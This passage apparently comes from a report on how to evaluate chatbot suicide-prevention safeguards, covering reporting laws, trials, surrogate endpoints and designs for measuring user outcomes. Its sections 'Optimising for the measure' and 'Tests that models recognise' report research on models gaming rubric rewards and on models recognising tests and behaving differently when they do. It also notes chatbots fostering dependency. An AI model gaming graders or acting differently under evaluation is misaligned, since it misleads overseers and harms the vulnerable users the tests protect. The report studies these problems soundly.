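A count of notices can also be the same for very different results. Suppose that two chatbots each issue 10,000 notices in a year, and both operators report that figure. One chatbot sends a single notice to each of 10,000 people, and 3,000 of them contact a service. The other sends 20 notices to each of 500 people, and 50 of them contact one.

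Changes over time will be just as hard to interpret. The number of notices rises when a chatbot gains users, detects more people in danger, or raises more false alarms. If every flag from the detector in the earlier example led to a notice, almost nine-tenths of notices would go to people who did not need them. An operator that reduced these false alarms might report far fewer notices and appear to be doing less.

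A July 2025 draft of the law would have required operators to report different counts: how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025). Comparing the first count with the number of notices would have given some idea of how often recognition led to a referral. The second could have discouraged good practice, because it would have treated a chatbot that asked directly about suicide, as QPR teaches gatekeepers to do, the same as one that introduced the subject harmfully.

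The legislature has since changed the law but not the reporting duty. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It replaces the earlier rules for users known to be minors with much more detailed ones, most of which take effect in July 2027 (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). Another bill to amend the law stalled in August (CalMatters, 2026, *SB 300*).

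When operators determine that a child is in credible and imminent danger, the law requires them to notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct way to connect to a crisis line, or do both. Lecher describes this as a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but an operator can comply without alerting them. A one-tap connection could make it easier for a child to call after a referral, and operators could easily count how often children use it, though the law does not require them to.

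Several other provisions in Adam's Law will generate evidence about children, though not a public figure for outcomes:

- **Risk assessments.** Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must evaluate its potential to harm children. An operator that uses only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests.
- **Tests with families.** By January 2028, and every two years after that, an operator must test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features.
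- **Records of serious cases.** If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.
- **Independent audits.** Large operators need their first audit by January 2029. The auditor must describe how the operator tested whether its safeguards work, and the operator must publish a summary.

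The tests with families are the only item on this list that requires operators to study how people use a safeguard. Operators could learn, for example, that parents cannot find the alert setting, but the tests only cover whether the feature is usable. An auditor could also accept a test on simulated conversations as evidence that a safeguard works, since the law does not require the testing to involve children or follow what happens to them.

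### Trials that measure users' wellbeing

Some trials have measured how chatbot users feel. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

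Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is a better estimate of Therabot's effect than the 6.1-point drop, because some people would have improved anyway. Even 3.5 may be too high, because everyone knew which group they were in and people on a waiting list may put off finding other help.

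The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger or the chatbot replied inappropriately. These precautions were sensible, but they limit the result to a supervised chatbot and people at lower risk. We cannot infer from it whether an unsupervised chatbot would help someone who is thinking about suicide.

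People use general assistants differently, often for homework or work, with personal problems mixed in. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

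People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may have chosen to use it more, since participants decided how long to spend. The trial can compare voice with text, but because it had no group without a chatbot, it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people better or worse off.

The Koko trial provides evidence on link 3 of the chain, based on users' own reports. The Therabot trial provides evidence on links 4 and 5, but the chatbot itself provided the help, and the trial measured symptoms in people who were not actively suicidal. Neither trial followed suicidal users from a chatbot's reply to a crisis service and then to later suicidal thoughts or attempts. Multiplying Koko's figure by Therabot's would not fill this gap, because the trials involved different people and different kinds of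 help.

### A medical test of models with and without users

A general medicine study led by researchers at the University of Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), tested directly whether a model's good scores carry over to the people who use it. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

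The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked, such as a search engine. They also gave the models the same situations without a human user.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

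Participants given a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left important symptoms out of their messages, so the model lacked information it needed. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant did not include it in the final answer. Both problems can also occur in conversations about suicide. A user may hint at a plan without stating it, or overlook a crisis line number in the middle of a long reply.

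The comparison is limited because the participants were healthy people working through a written case. Someone with real symptoms might have described them more carefully, though a person in a suicidal crisis might be less careful. Newer models have replaced all three, and they may be better at asking for missing details. Calling a crisis line is also simpler than choosing between several diagnoses, although fear and reluctance can make it harder to do.

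Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated patients played by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted where real people would go wrong. The newer tests of distress recognition, including OpenAI's and K-Bench, also rely on simulated users, so their scores could overstate how well the same models would do with real people, even if every simulated message looked realistic.

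## When a proxy measure can stand in for a user outcome

Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled only survivors whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to such a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

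The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a proxy measure that a trial uses in place of the final outcome. A trial with a surrogate endpoint depends on the treatment's effect on the proxy predicting its effect on the outcome. The extra beats predicted death, but the drugs' effect on the beats did not predict their effect on deaths.

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe three reasons why surrogates fail, and each has a counterpart in suicide prevention. The surrogate may accompany the outcome without causing it, as when confident teachers help more pupils because pupils already trust them. It may capture only one of several routes to the outcome, so a count of referrals misses people whom a conversation helped directly. Or the treatment may affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate, as the drugs in CAST seem to have done. Similarly, a chatbot could name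 a crisis line in every reply and also lead a user to stop confiding in anyone else.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. His idea was that testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid way of testing whether it affects the outcome. Let Z be the group a person is in (treatment or control), S the surrogate and T the outcome. Prentice wrote his criteria for the time until an event such as death. For an outcome that either happens or does not, they are roughly:

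1. P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate predicts the outcome.
2. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Once we know a person's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they had tells us nothing more about their risk.
3. E[P(T | S) | Z] ≠ E[P(T | S)]. E stands for an average. The change that the treatment makes to the surrogate must be one that alters people's average risk.

The second criterion is the hardest to meet. If extra heartbeats had captured the whole effect of the drugs in CAST, patients taking the drugs would have been safer, or at least no worse off. For a gatekeeper course, S might be a teacher's confidence and T a suicide attempt by one of her pupils. The criterion would then require pupils of equally confident teachers to face the same risk whether or not the teacher had taken the course. Confidence does not meet it if the course also teaches something useful that a confidence rating misses.

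The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. The second criterion requires researchers to show that no effect is left over, but a small trial will often find no significant remainder even when there is one. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that a measure can also meet the criteria without any causal link between the effects on the surrogate and the outcome, because something else may influence both. A treatment can even improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

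### Comparing effects across trials

Later methods use many trials instead of one. Each trial i supplies two numbers: the treatment's effect on the surrogate (γᵢ) and its effect on the outcome (θᵢ). The statisticians Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes related them in 1997 as follows:

θᵢ ~ N(α + βγᵢ, τ²)

This describes a straight line with scatter around it. For a good surrogate, the intercept α is 0, so a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged should not affect the outcome either. The slope β is not 0, and the scatter τ² is small. A perfect surrogate would have no scatter.

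Suppose that many trials of referral programmes fitted such a line, with each extra percentage point of referral uptake associated with a 0.4% fall in suicide attempts, and that τ was 3 percentage points. For a new programme that raised uptake by ten points, the model would predict a 4% fall in attempts, with a 95% range from a 10% fall to a 2% rise. Uptake would have to rise by about 15 points (1.96 × 3 / 0.4) before the whole range included only falls in attempts. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect.

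They also report a trial-level R², the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, rates a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72. A correlation among patients in a single trial cannot replace the trial-level R², because it does not show what happens to the outcome when a treatment changes the surrogate.

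Weir and Taylor set out three levels of evidence for a surrogate. At the lowest, its link to the outcome is only plausible. At the middle level, observational studies have found that the two go together. The highest level requires randomised trials, in the same condition and with the same type of treatment, showing that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Generalising from negative results requires the same care. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result to patients with other kinds of heart disease. Similarly, a measure validated for teachers would need new evidence before anyone relied on it for chatbots.

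Medicine often falls short of this standard. Among US cancer drug approvals that relied on surrogates, 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival. Surrogates also tend to make treatments look better. In a comparison of 185 trials, effects were 28% to 48% larger on average in trials with surrogate endpoints than in those that measured final outcomes.

### How well five proxies pass the test

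Few trials of gatekeeper training have counted suicide attempts, and trials of chatbots have not got that far, so there are too few points to draw such a line for any of their proxies. A more modest version is possible, with staff referrals as the outcome. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours* gives effect sizes for three controlled studies that measured both. (Its reviewers calculated these themselves, and for the Georgia trial they are lower than those on the researchers' slides.)

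| Study | Effect on a proxy | Effect on referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Wyman and colleagues, QPR against a waiting list | Self-efficacy: 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Cross and colleagues, QPR with practice against QPR alone | Observed skill: 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Reis and Cornell, QPR against no training | Knowledge: 0.20 | −0.37 |

None of the three found a gain in referrals similar to the gain in the proxy. Reis and Cornell surveyed 410 counsellors and teachers in Virginia. Those who had taken QPR knew more, but they reported fewer referrals and had questioned fewer potentially suicidal students. They had made more contracts with students, presumably agreements not to self-harm. The study took no measurements before the course, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

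Little evidence supports using knowledge as a proxy. Gains in knowledge did not predict referrals in Georgia, and knowledge did not predict helping in the Dutch study. A link is still plausible, because a teacher who does not know that hopelessness is a warning sign may overlook it.

Self-efficacy has somewhat more support as a proxy, because confident people helped more often in the Australian programme and in Kuhlman and colleagues' study, but the Dutch study found no such link. All of this evidence is about what trainees do, not how the suicidal person fares. In the study with actors, confidence ratings also failed to reflect the benefit of practice, so if skill matters to the person in distress, self-efficacy fails Prentice's second criterion.

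Of the three gatekeeper measures, observed skill is the best candidate to stand in for a user outcome, because a suicidal person experiences what the helper says rather than what the helper knows. The crisis-line trial of ASIST is consistent with this, though it cannot show that any one skill caused the callers' improvement. The counsellors' overall ratings did not improve, so a measure of skill may be useful only if it records the specific behaviours that help.

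A compliance rate has to pass two tests. A good score on test conversations must predict good replies to real users, and good replies must lead to better outcomes. OpenAI has studied the first. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the company's tests on hard conversations with the rate of unsafe replies in live ChatGPT traffic across three model updates. For self-harm, they found:

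| Update | Failing replies in the hard test | Unsafe replies per 100,000 live replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 5.1% to 7.2% | 5.6 to 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 7.2% to 4.7% | 5.5 to 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |

The test results moved in the same direction as live results for two of the three updates, but they greatly overstated the last improvement. Test failures fell by 72%, while unsafe live replies fell by about a quarter. Even that fall may be due to chance, since the samples of live traffic imply only about ten unsafe replies from GPT-5.2 and 26 from GPT-5.4.

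The researchers also looked at eight other kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the hard tests predicted the direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses concerned extremist content, where the tests had found no failures in any model. When the researchers instead replayed real conversations and let the new model write the next reply, they predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases.

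OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that the model beat its predecessors on all the tests with simulated users, which cover self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. In live traffic, however, replies that encouraged harmful dependency rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, far more than chance would explain. The replay method had predicted a rate of 10.6, so the model may have been answering different kinds of conversation rather than handling the same kinds worse. Either way, better test scores did not mean that users received fewer such replies.

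The second test, whether good replies lead to better outcomes, remains unresolved. No published trial seems to have compared outcomes for users of models with high and low compliance rates. Rein and colleagues found that their benchmark's scores were only weakly linked even to the clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

A referral count is weaker still, because in the Koko trial it would not have shown the effect of the extra messages. Referral uptake would be a better surrogate because it measures something the person did. The evidence that uptake is associated with better outcomes, such as that from the SEYLE pupils who chose to attend an interview, is middle-level at most.

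### Optimising for the measure

A proxy can lose its value once people start trying to improve it, an idea often called Goodhart's law. A QPR instructor could raise quiz scores by drilling the answers, but has limited time and little reason to do so. An AI developer can train a model on thousands of replies, rewarding each one according to the same kind of written guide later used for testing. Training can then raise the model's test scores by favoring replies that follow the guide but don't help the user.

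*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening in medical advice. The researchers trained a small language model by rewarding it for each checklist item it satisfied. Its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but on the same questions, its score on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, its answers were four times as long, and in one case that needed an ambulance, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

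The reward was a weighted sum of checklist items, so a reminder to drink water could earn as much as a correct judgement of how urgent the case was, and the reminder was much easier to produce. Deleting the most important advice from sample answers lowered the reward by less than one point, while mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by seven. Shortening the answers did not solve the problem. Grouping the same checklist items, so that a group earned nothing unless every item in it was right, recovered about a third of the loss.

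DistressBench adds up weighted criteria in much the same way. This does limited harm in a test, but if a developer trained a model to maximize the sum, the model could learn to make up for omitting a crisis line by meeting several easier criteria. VERA-MH would be harder to exploit because the most serious fault decides the rating.

A better grader makes a proxy measure more reliable, but the measure can still miss faults in the answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with graders of different quality. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned medical credit that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even with the strong grader, judges who did not see the grading checklist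 preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the checklist hardly penalised these faults.

Both studies used fairly small models and relied on other models as judges, and neither was about people in crisis, so they do not show that training has made ChatGPT worse at helping distressed users. The clinicians who rated OpenAI's October 2025 update found an improvement, though a smaller one than the automated grader measured. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's test materials private so that developers cannot train on them, but developers can still train their models towards the same general idea of a good reply.

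### Tests that models recognise

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 records of the model's work and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 99% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. These tests covered coding, mathematics and deception, so we do not know how easily models identify tests of distress recognition. Simulated users with unnatural habits, like the early ones in VERA-MH, could reveal that a conversation is a test.

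Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's reply, and there is some evidence that it does. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it had voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of those where it had not. But the tasks that aroused suspicion may have been more obviously dangerous, and the paper found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes causal evidence from an experiment in which stated awareness of a test made another model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. More refusals would not necessarily help a suicidal user.

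Developers cannot rely on models to mention that they might be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents about how safety tests work, and the models scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

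GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of replayed real conversations as tests, so replaying them largely avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Unsafe self-harm replies from GPT-5.4 occurred about once in 27,000, so the method can detect them. However, it tests only one new reply per conversation, so it could miss harm that builds up over many replies.

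### The case for relying on proxies

Despite these problems, evaluators have good reasons to use proxies. Deaths are too rare to be the main criterion, as the 2018 review of school programmes argues. But this does not justify measuring only knowledge or compliance, because referral uptake and suicidal thoughts are far more common and researchers can ask people about both.

Some replies are also plainly wrong whatever happens next, such as telling a suicidal user that their family would be better off without them. Correcting these replies does not require evidence that they affect user outcomes. Counting them is therefore a useful safety measure, although a low count does not show that the remaining replies help anyone.

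Waiting for outcomes would also leave known faults in place for months or years. Drug regulators faced a similar problem during the AIDS epidemic. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration introduced accelerated approval, which allows it to approve drugs for serious illnesses based on a surrogate endpoint. Weir and Taylor favour such conditional approvals, provided later trials measure the outcomes patients care about.

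However, an exception can become routine. In 2018, 43 of the 59 drugs that the agency licensed had some form of expedited approval, and many were for conditions such as gout and high blood pressure, which are not immediately life-threatening and already have treatments. An AI developer could reasonably release a model that looks safer on tests, but the case for doing so is weaker if nobody checks what happened to users.

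### Where the comparison with gatekeepers breaks down

Some of the doubts about gatekeeper training apply less to AI. A teacher may forget her training before she needs it, or never meet a suicidal pupil. A developer's change takes effect in every conversation from the day of release and does not fade with time. A real improvement in replies should therefore lose less of its effect at the first two links of the chain than an improvement in a teacher's knowledge does. Researchers can also read the model's replies instead of relying on recall.

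A model does not apply what it has learned consistently. On DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% in single-message conversations and 68.5% in longer ones, though the longer ones may have been harder. A later update can also undo an improvement, as happened in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated users.

The comparison still holds at the later links. A user has to accept help from a chatbot, as a pupil has to accept it from a teacher, and neither the chatbot nor the teacher can shorten a waiting list or improve the treatment that follows.

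AI adds another risk, which is that a system meant to help a user may make them worse. A teacher who responds clumsily can do harm too, but pupils do not usually talk to a teacher for hours every night, as some users may with a chatbot. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an audit that scores chatbots for harms like these, such as agreeing with a user's suicidal conclusions or presenting themselves as a replacement for other people.

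Rein and colleagues published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each in which testers tried to provoke mistakes from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Eighteen contained at least one violation. Ten involved emotional dependency and ten involved reinforcement of psychosis. Because the testers were seeking failures, these figures do not show how often ordinary users have such conversations. But someone in such a conversation could be given a crisis line number several times and still end up more isolated, and a referral count would record the referrals but not the isolation.

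## How user outcomes could be measured

AI developers can run experiments that few gatekeeper programmes could afford. Researchers running a school trial have to recruit schools, train staff and survey pupils, whereas a chatbot company can divide its users at random with a small software change. Companies already do this to compare products, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but to measure user outcomes they would also have to find out what happened to the users.

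### Random assignment to two safeguards

In the simplest design, the system randomly assigns each flagged user to one of two acceptable safeguards. One might show a crisis line's number, and the other might first ask what is holding the user back from seeking help, as Koko's messages did. Researchers compare how many people in each group contacted a service, or how they were doing a month later.

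Experts often do not know which safeguard is better, which makes the trial easier to justify. According to Platformer, there is little agreement on what a chatbot should do when a user mentions self-harm. A hotline notice or a suggestion to take a break is easy to ignore, and connecting the user directly to a person is still exploratory. A trial that left one group with no safeguard would be much harder to defend.

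People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in a background paper for its digital health advisers, favours control groups that match the treatment in everything except the part under test. A trial comparing two safeguards in the same app meets that standard almost automatically, because both groups keep the chatbot they already use.

However, the result shows only which safeguard is better, and both could be worse than no chatbot. The trial also covers only people whom the detector finds. If the model is updated halfway through, the result could be hard to apply to either version, even if both groups get the update on the same day to keep the comparison fair.

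### Staged release

Companies often release features gradually. If OpenAI released a feature to regions in random order, the regions still waiting could serve as controls, as the crisis centres waiting for ASIST did in Gould's trial. This is called a stepped-wedge design. The psychologist Patricia Arean described such designs to the FDA's advisers in November 2025, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

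Researchers would need only the release dates and the figures that regions already collect, such as crisis-line calls, hospital treatment for self-harm, and deaths. Nobody would have to answer a survey or link a conversation to a medical record.

The weakness of comparing regions is that regional totals dilute the feature's effect. If one in 20 of the people who would attempt suicide in a region uses the feature, and it prevents a tenth of their attempts, the regional total falls by 0.5%, which ordinary year-to-year variation would hide. If there are only a few regions, a local event such as a clinic closure could also affect the results more than the feature does.

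OpenAI's rollout of Trusted Contact, which began on 7 May 2026, would have been a good opportunity for this design. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned neither a random rollout order nor any outcome it planned to measure.

### Random encouragement to use a feature

A company can randomly choose which users see a prompt to add a trusted contact, even though it cannot randomly assign who has a friend willing to be one. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setting up the feature may be difficult for someone in crisis. A clear prompt might therefore raise enrolment a good deal.

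Researchers would compare everyone who got the prompt, whether or not they enrolled, with everyone who did not get it. Comparing enrolled users with the rest would be misleading, because people who have someone to name are probably safer to begin with.

Here is an invented example. The company shows the prompt to a random half of users who have recently shown signs of distress. Enrolment is 6% in that half and 1% in the other, and the shares who contact someone for help are 20.5% and 20.0%. The effect on people who enrolled because of the prompt is then:

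(20.5 − 20.0) / (6 − 1) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The calculation assumes that the prompt works only through enrolment. It would be wrong if reading the prompt led some people to ring a friend without enrolling. Low enrolment also means the trial must be very large. Detecting a rise from 20.0% to 20.5% takes about 101,000 people in each arm. If the company could assign the feature itself, and the feature raised everyone's chance of contacting help from 20% to 30%, about 290 people in each arm would be enough.

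Researchers must also follow everyone they randomised, not only those the system later flags. Someone who knows that the system may alert a friend might stop writing about suicide. The system would then flag fewer people in the prompted group, and the flagged users in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

### Follow-up by survey or health records

With users' permission, researchers can send them questionnaires weeks after a conversation or check hospital and death records. These show how users changed, but to learn whether a safeguard caused the change, researchers also need to assign safeguards at random and compare the groups.

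Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, propose a detailed version for adolescents. The researchers work for Crisis Text Line, which supports people in crisis by text message. They suggest giving short surveys several times a day to young people at high risk, for example after a hospital stay. Participants would report their mood, any suicidal thoughts and whether they had turned to a parent, a therapist or a chatbot.

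The researchers could match these answers to conversations by running a public model through their own interface, which would save every transcript but would not be the app participants normally use. Or participants could download their chats and share them, which is more realistic but takes effort. Either method could show whether suicidal thoughts rise or fall after someone uses a chatbot. It would be hard to tell why, because a bad evening may lead to both the conversation and the thoughts.

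Health records do not depend on anyone answering a survey, but they miss attempts that never reach a hospital. They can also make a good safeguard look harmful. If the safeguard persuades more people to get medical care after an attempt, recorded attempts can rise even if actual attempts fall.

### An invented trial of suicide attempts

Suppose that 5% of flagged users attempt suicide during follow-up, and that a better safeguard would reduce this to 4.5%. These rates are invented. A trial with the usual 80% power to detect this difference would need about 28,400 people in each arm, or 56,800 in total.

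That is a small number for OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. If the October 2025 rate of 0.15% still holds, about 1.8 million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The trial needs only 3% as many people, so the company could fill both arms in under two weeks even if only one in 50 agreed to take part.

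Keeping in touch with these people would be much harder. The Dutch gatekeeper study lost 88% of its participants within three months. With the same loss, only about 3,400 people in each arm would report an outcome, and the chance of detecting the improvement would fall from 80% to about 16%. The table shows how this and other changes affect the size of the trial.

| Assumption | People needed in each arm |
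|---|---|
| Attempts fall from 5% to 4.5%, and everyone reports | 28,400 |
| The same, but records capture only half of attempts | 58,000 |
| The same, but 88% do not answer the survey | 237,000 |
| Attempts fall from 5% to 4.89%, and everyone reports | 583,000 |

The last row may be closer to what a better referral message could achieve. In the Koko trial, reported use of crisis services rose by nine percentage points among people who answered the survey. If using a service cut the risk of an attempt by a quarter, as in the earlier invented example, that rise would reduce attempts by only about 2%.

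OpenAI has enough users for any of these trials, but recruiting more people does not correct for biased answers. Suppose that the new safeguard does nothing, so 5% of people attempt suicide in both arms. In the control arm, 12% of everyone answers the survey. In the other arm, people who attempted suicide are slightly less willing to answer, perhaps because they feel the chatbot let them down, and only 10% of them do. The apparent rate of attempts in that arm is:

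(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.12) = 4.2%

A useless safeguard now seems to prevent more attempts than the trial was designed to detect. With 237,000 people in each arm, this false result would be highly statistically significant. A smaller trial that tracks nearly everyone, through records or repeated contact, would be better than a huge one that relies on the people who happen to reply.

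### Which outcomes to measure first

A developer could work through four outcomes, from the most common to the rarest:

1. **Contact with help, within days.** Crisis services should confirm it where possible, because a click on a link does not show that anyone got through. A trial would need about 1,200 people in each arm to detect a rise from 16.1% to 20.5%, the difference in the Koko trial when non-responders count as not having used a service.
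2. **Suicidal thoughts, within weeks.** Researchers should use a validated scale, meaning a questionnaire already checked against clinical interviews or later behaviour. They should give it to everyone in the trial, including people who never contacted a service.
3. **Suicide attempts, within months.** Surveys and hospital records each miss some attempts, so a trial should use both.
4. **Deaths, over years.** If one flagged user in 1,000 died by suicide during follow-up, detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1.5 million people in each arm. Single trials should record deaths, but only several trials together are likely to show a difference.

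The early outcomes are easier to interpret together. When fewer users contact a service, the conversation itself may have helped if their suicidal thoughts also decline, but the chatbot may be keeping them from better help if those thoughts get worse. For this reason, Zuromski and colleagues want studies to record treatment as well as symptoms.

### Measuring harms

Some users may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts once they learn that the system can alert someone. The company would then see fewer flags and might conclude that users were safer. To tell whether users are having fewer suicidal thoughts or only disclosing fewer, researchers need to ask both groups, outside the chatbot, whether they have had such thoughts and whether they have hidden any from it.

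False alarms affect both the user and the person who gets the alert. OpenAI acknowledges that even after human review, a Trusted Contact notification may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. A follow-up survey could ask users whether they were in danger and whether the alert helped or damaged their relationship with the contact. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association also told the FDA's advisers that people often ignore frequent alerts.

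Unwanted police contact is rarer and more serious. OpenAI says it may share information about a teenager with emergency responders, and many of Koko's reluctant users were afraid of the police. A trial can easily miss a rare harm like this. If none of 3,400 respondents reported an unwanted visit, the true rate could still be about one in 1,100. Among 1.8 million flagged users, that rate would mean about 1,600 visits.

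A safeguard may also interrupt people who are not in crisis, such as a novelist or a student who asks what suicide is. Researchers should survey some wrongly flagged users and count how often they gave up on a harmless task. People in crisis may also dislike a referral. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing.

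Other harms build up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which can occur even if no single reply is unsafe. A survey the next day would not detect them, so a trial should measure sleep and social contact for several weeks.

### Privacy, consent and the duty to respond

Linking a conversation about suicide to a hospital record creates a file that could do great damage if it leaked. Users may also not want an AI company to know they were in hospital. An independent research group could hold the records, receive only a code and the assigned safeguard for each user from the company, and send back only totals. This would reduce the risk, but users would still have to trust two organisations.

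Consent is difficult to obtain because the users the trial most needs to study are in crisis when it begins. A long consent form could delay help, and someone in crisis may not be able to weigh the decision. A company could ask users in advance, when they are well, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could also assign each user one of two accepted messages without asking, then request permission a few days later to follow up. An ethics committee might allow that for two similar messages, but probably not for a feature that contacts a user's family.

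Once a survey shows that someone is in danger, researchers may have to act. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes a system in which staff reviewed answers three times a day. An answer above 4 on a scale from 0 to 6 also triggered an automatic message to the team, who tried to reach the participant within 15 minutes and called the parents if there was no response. If 5% of the 56,800 people in the invented trial gave such an answer on the same day, the team would have to contact 2,840 people.

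*Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) recommends real-time response, among other practices. *SIMON*, a four-week monitoring study, deliberately left it out. The researchers argued that acute risk has no agreed definition, and phones uploaded the data only when they had Wi-Fi. Instead, they told participants in advance whether anyone would act on their answers and repeatedly showed them helpline details.

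Responding to participants' reports can also change the results. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting participants each time they report self-injury may discourage them from reporting it. In a trial of two safeguards, a call from a trained person might help far more than either safeguard, which would make the two look equally effective. Participants' safety justifies this effect on the results, but researchers should report how many calls they made in each group.

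### Legal exposure and control of the data

A company takes a legal risk by measuring outcomes. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated California cases intended to file more lawsuits. If an experiment found more suicide attempts among users of one version of ChatGPT than another, those lawyers might use the result against the company. A cautious legal department could reasonably prefer not to run the experiment, but users would then remain exposed to any harm it would have detected.

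At the FDA meeting, Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that liability usually falls on whoever deploys a medical AI tool. He called for ways to estimate and insure against the risk. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen was concerned that companies might use FDA authorisation as a defence when people seek compensation. Legal protection for companies that publish their trial results would need to leave injured users free to sue.

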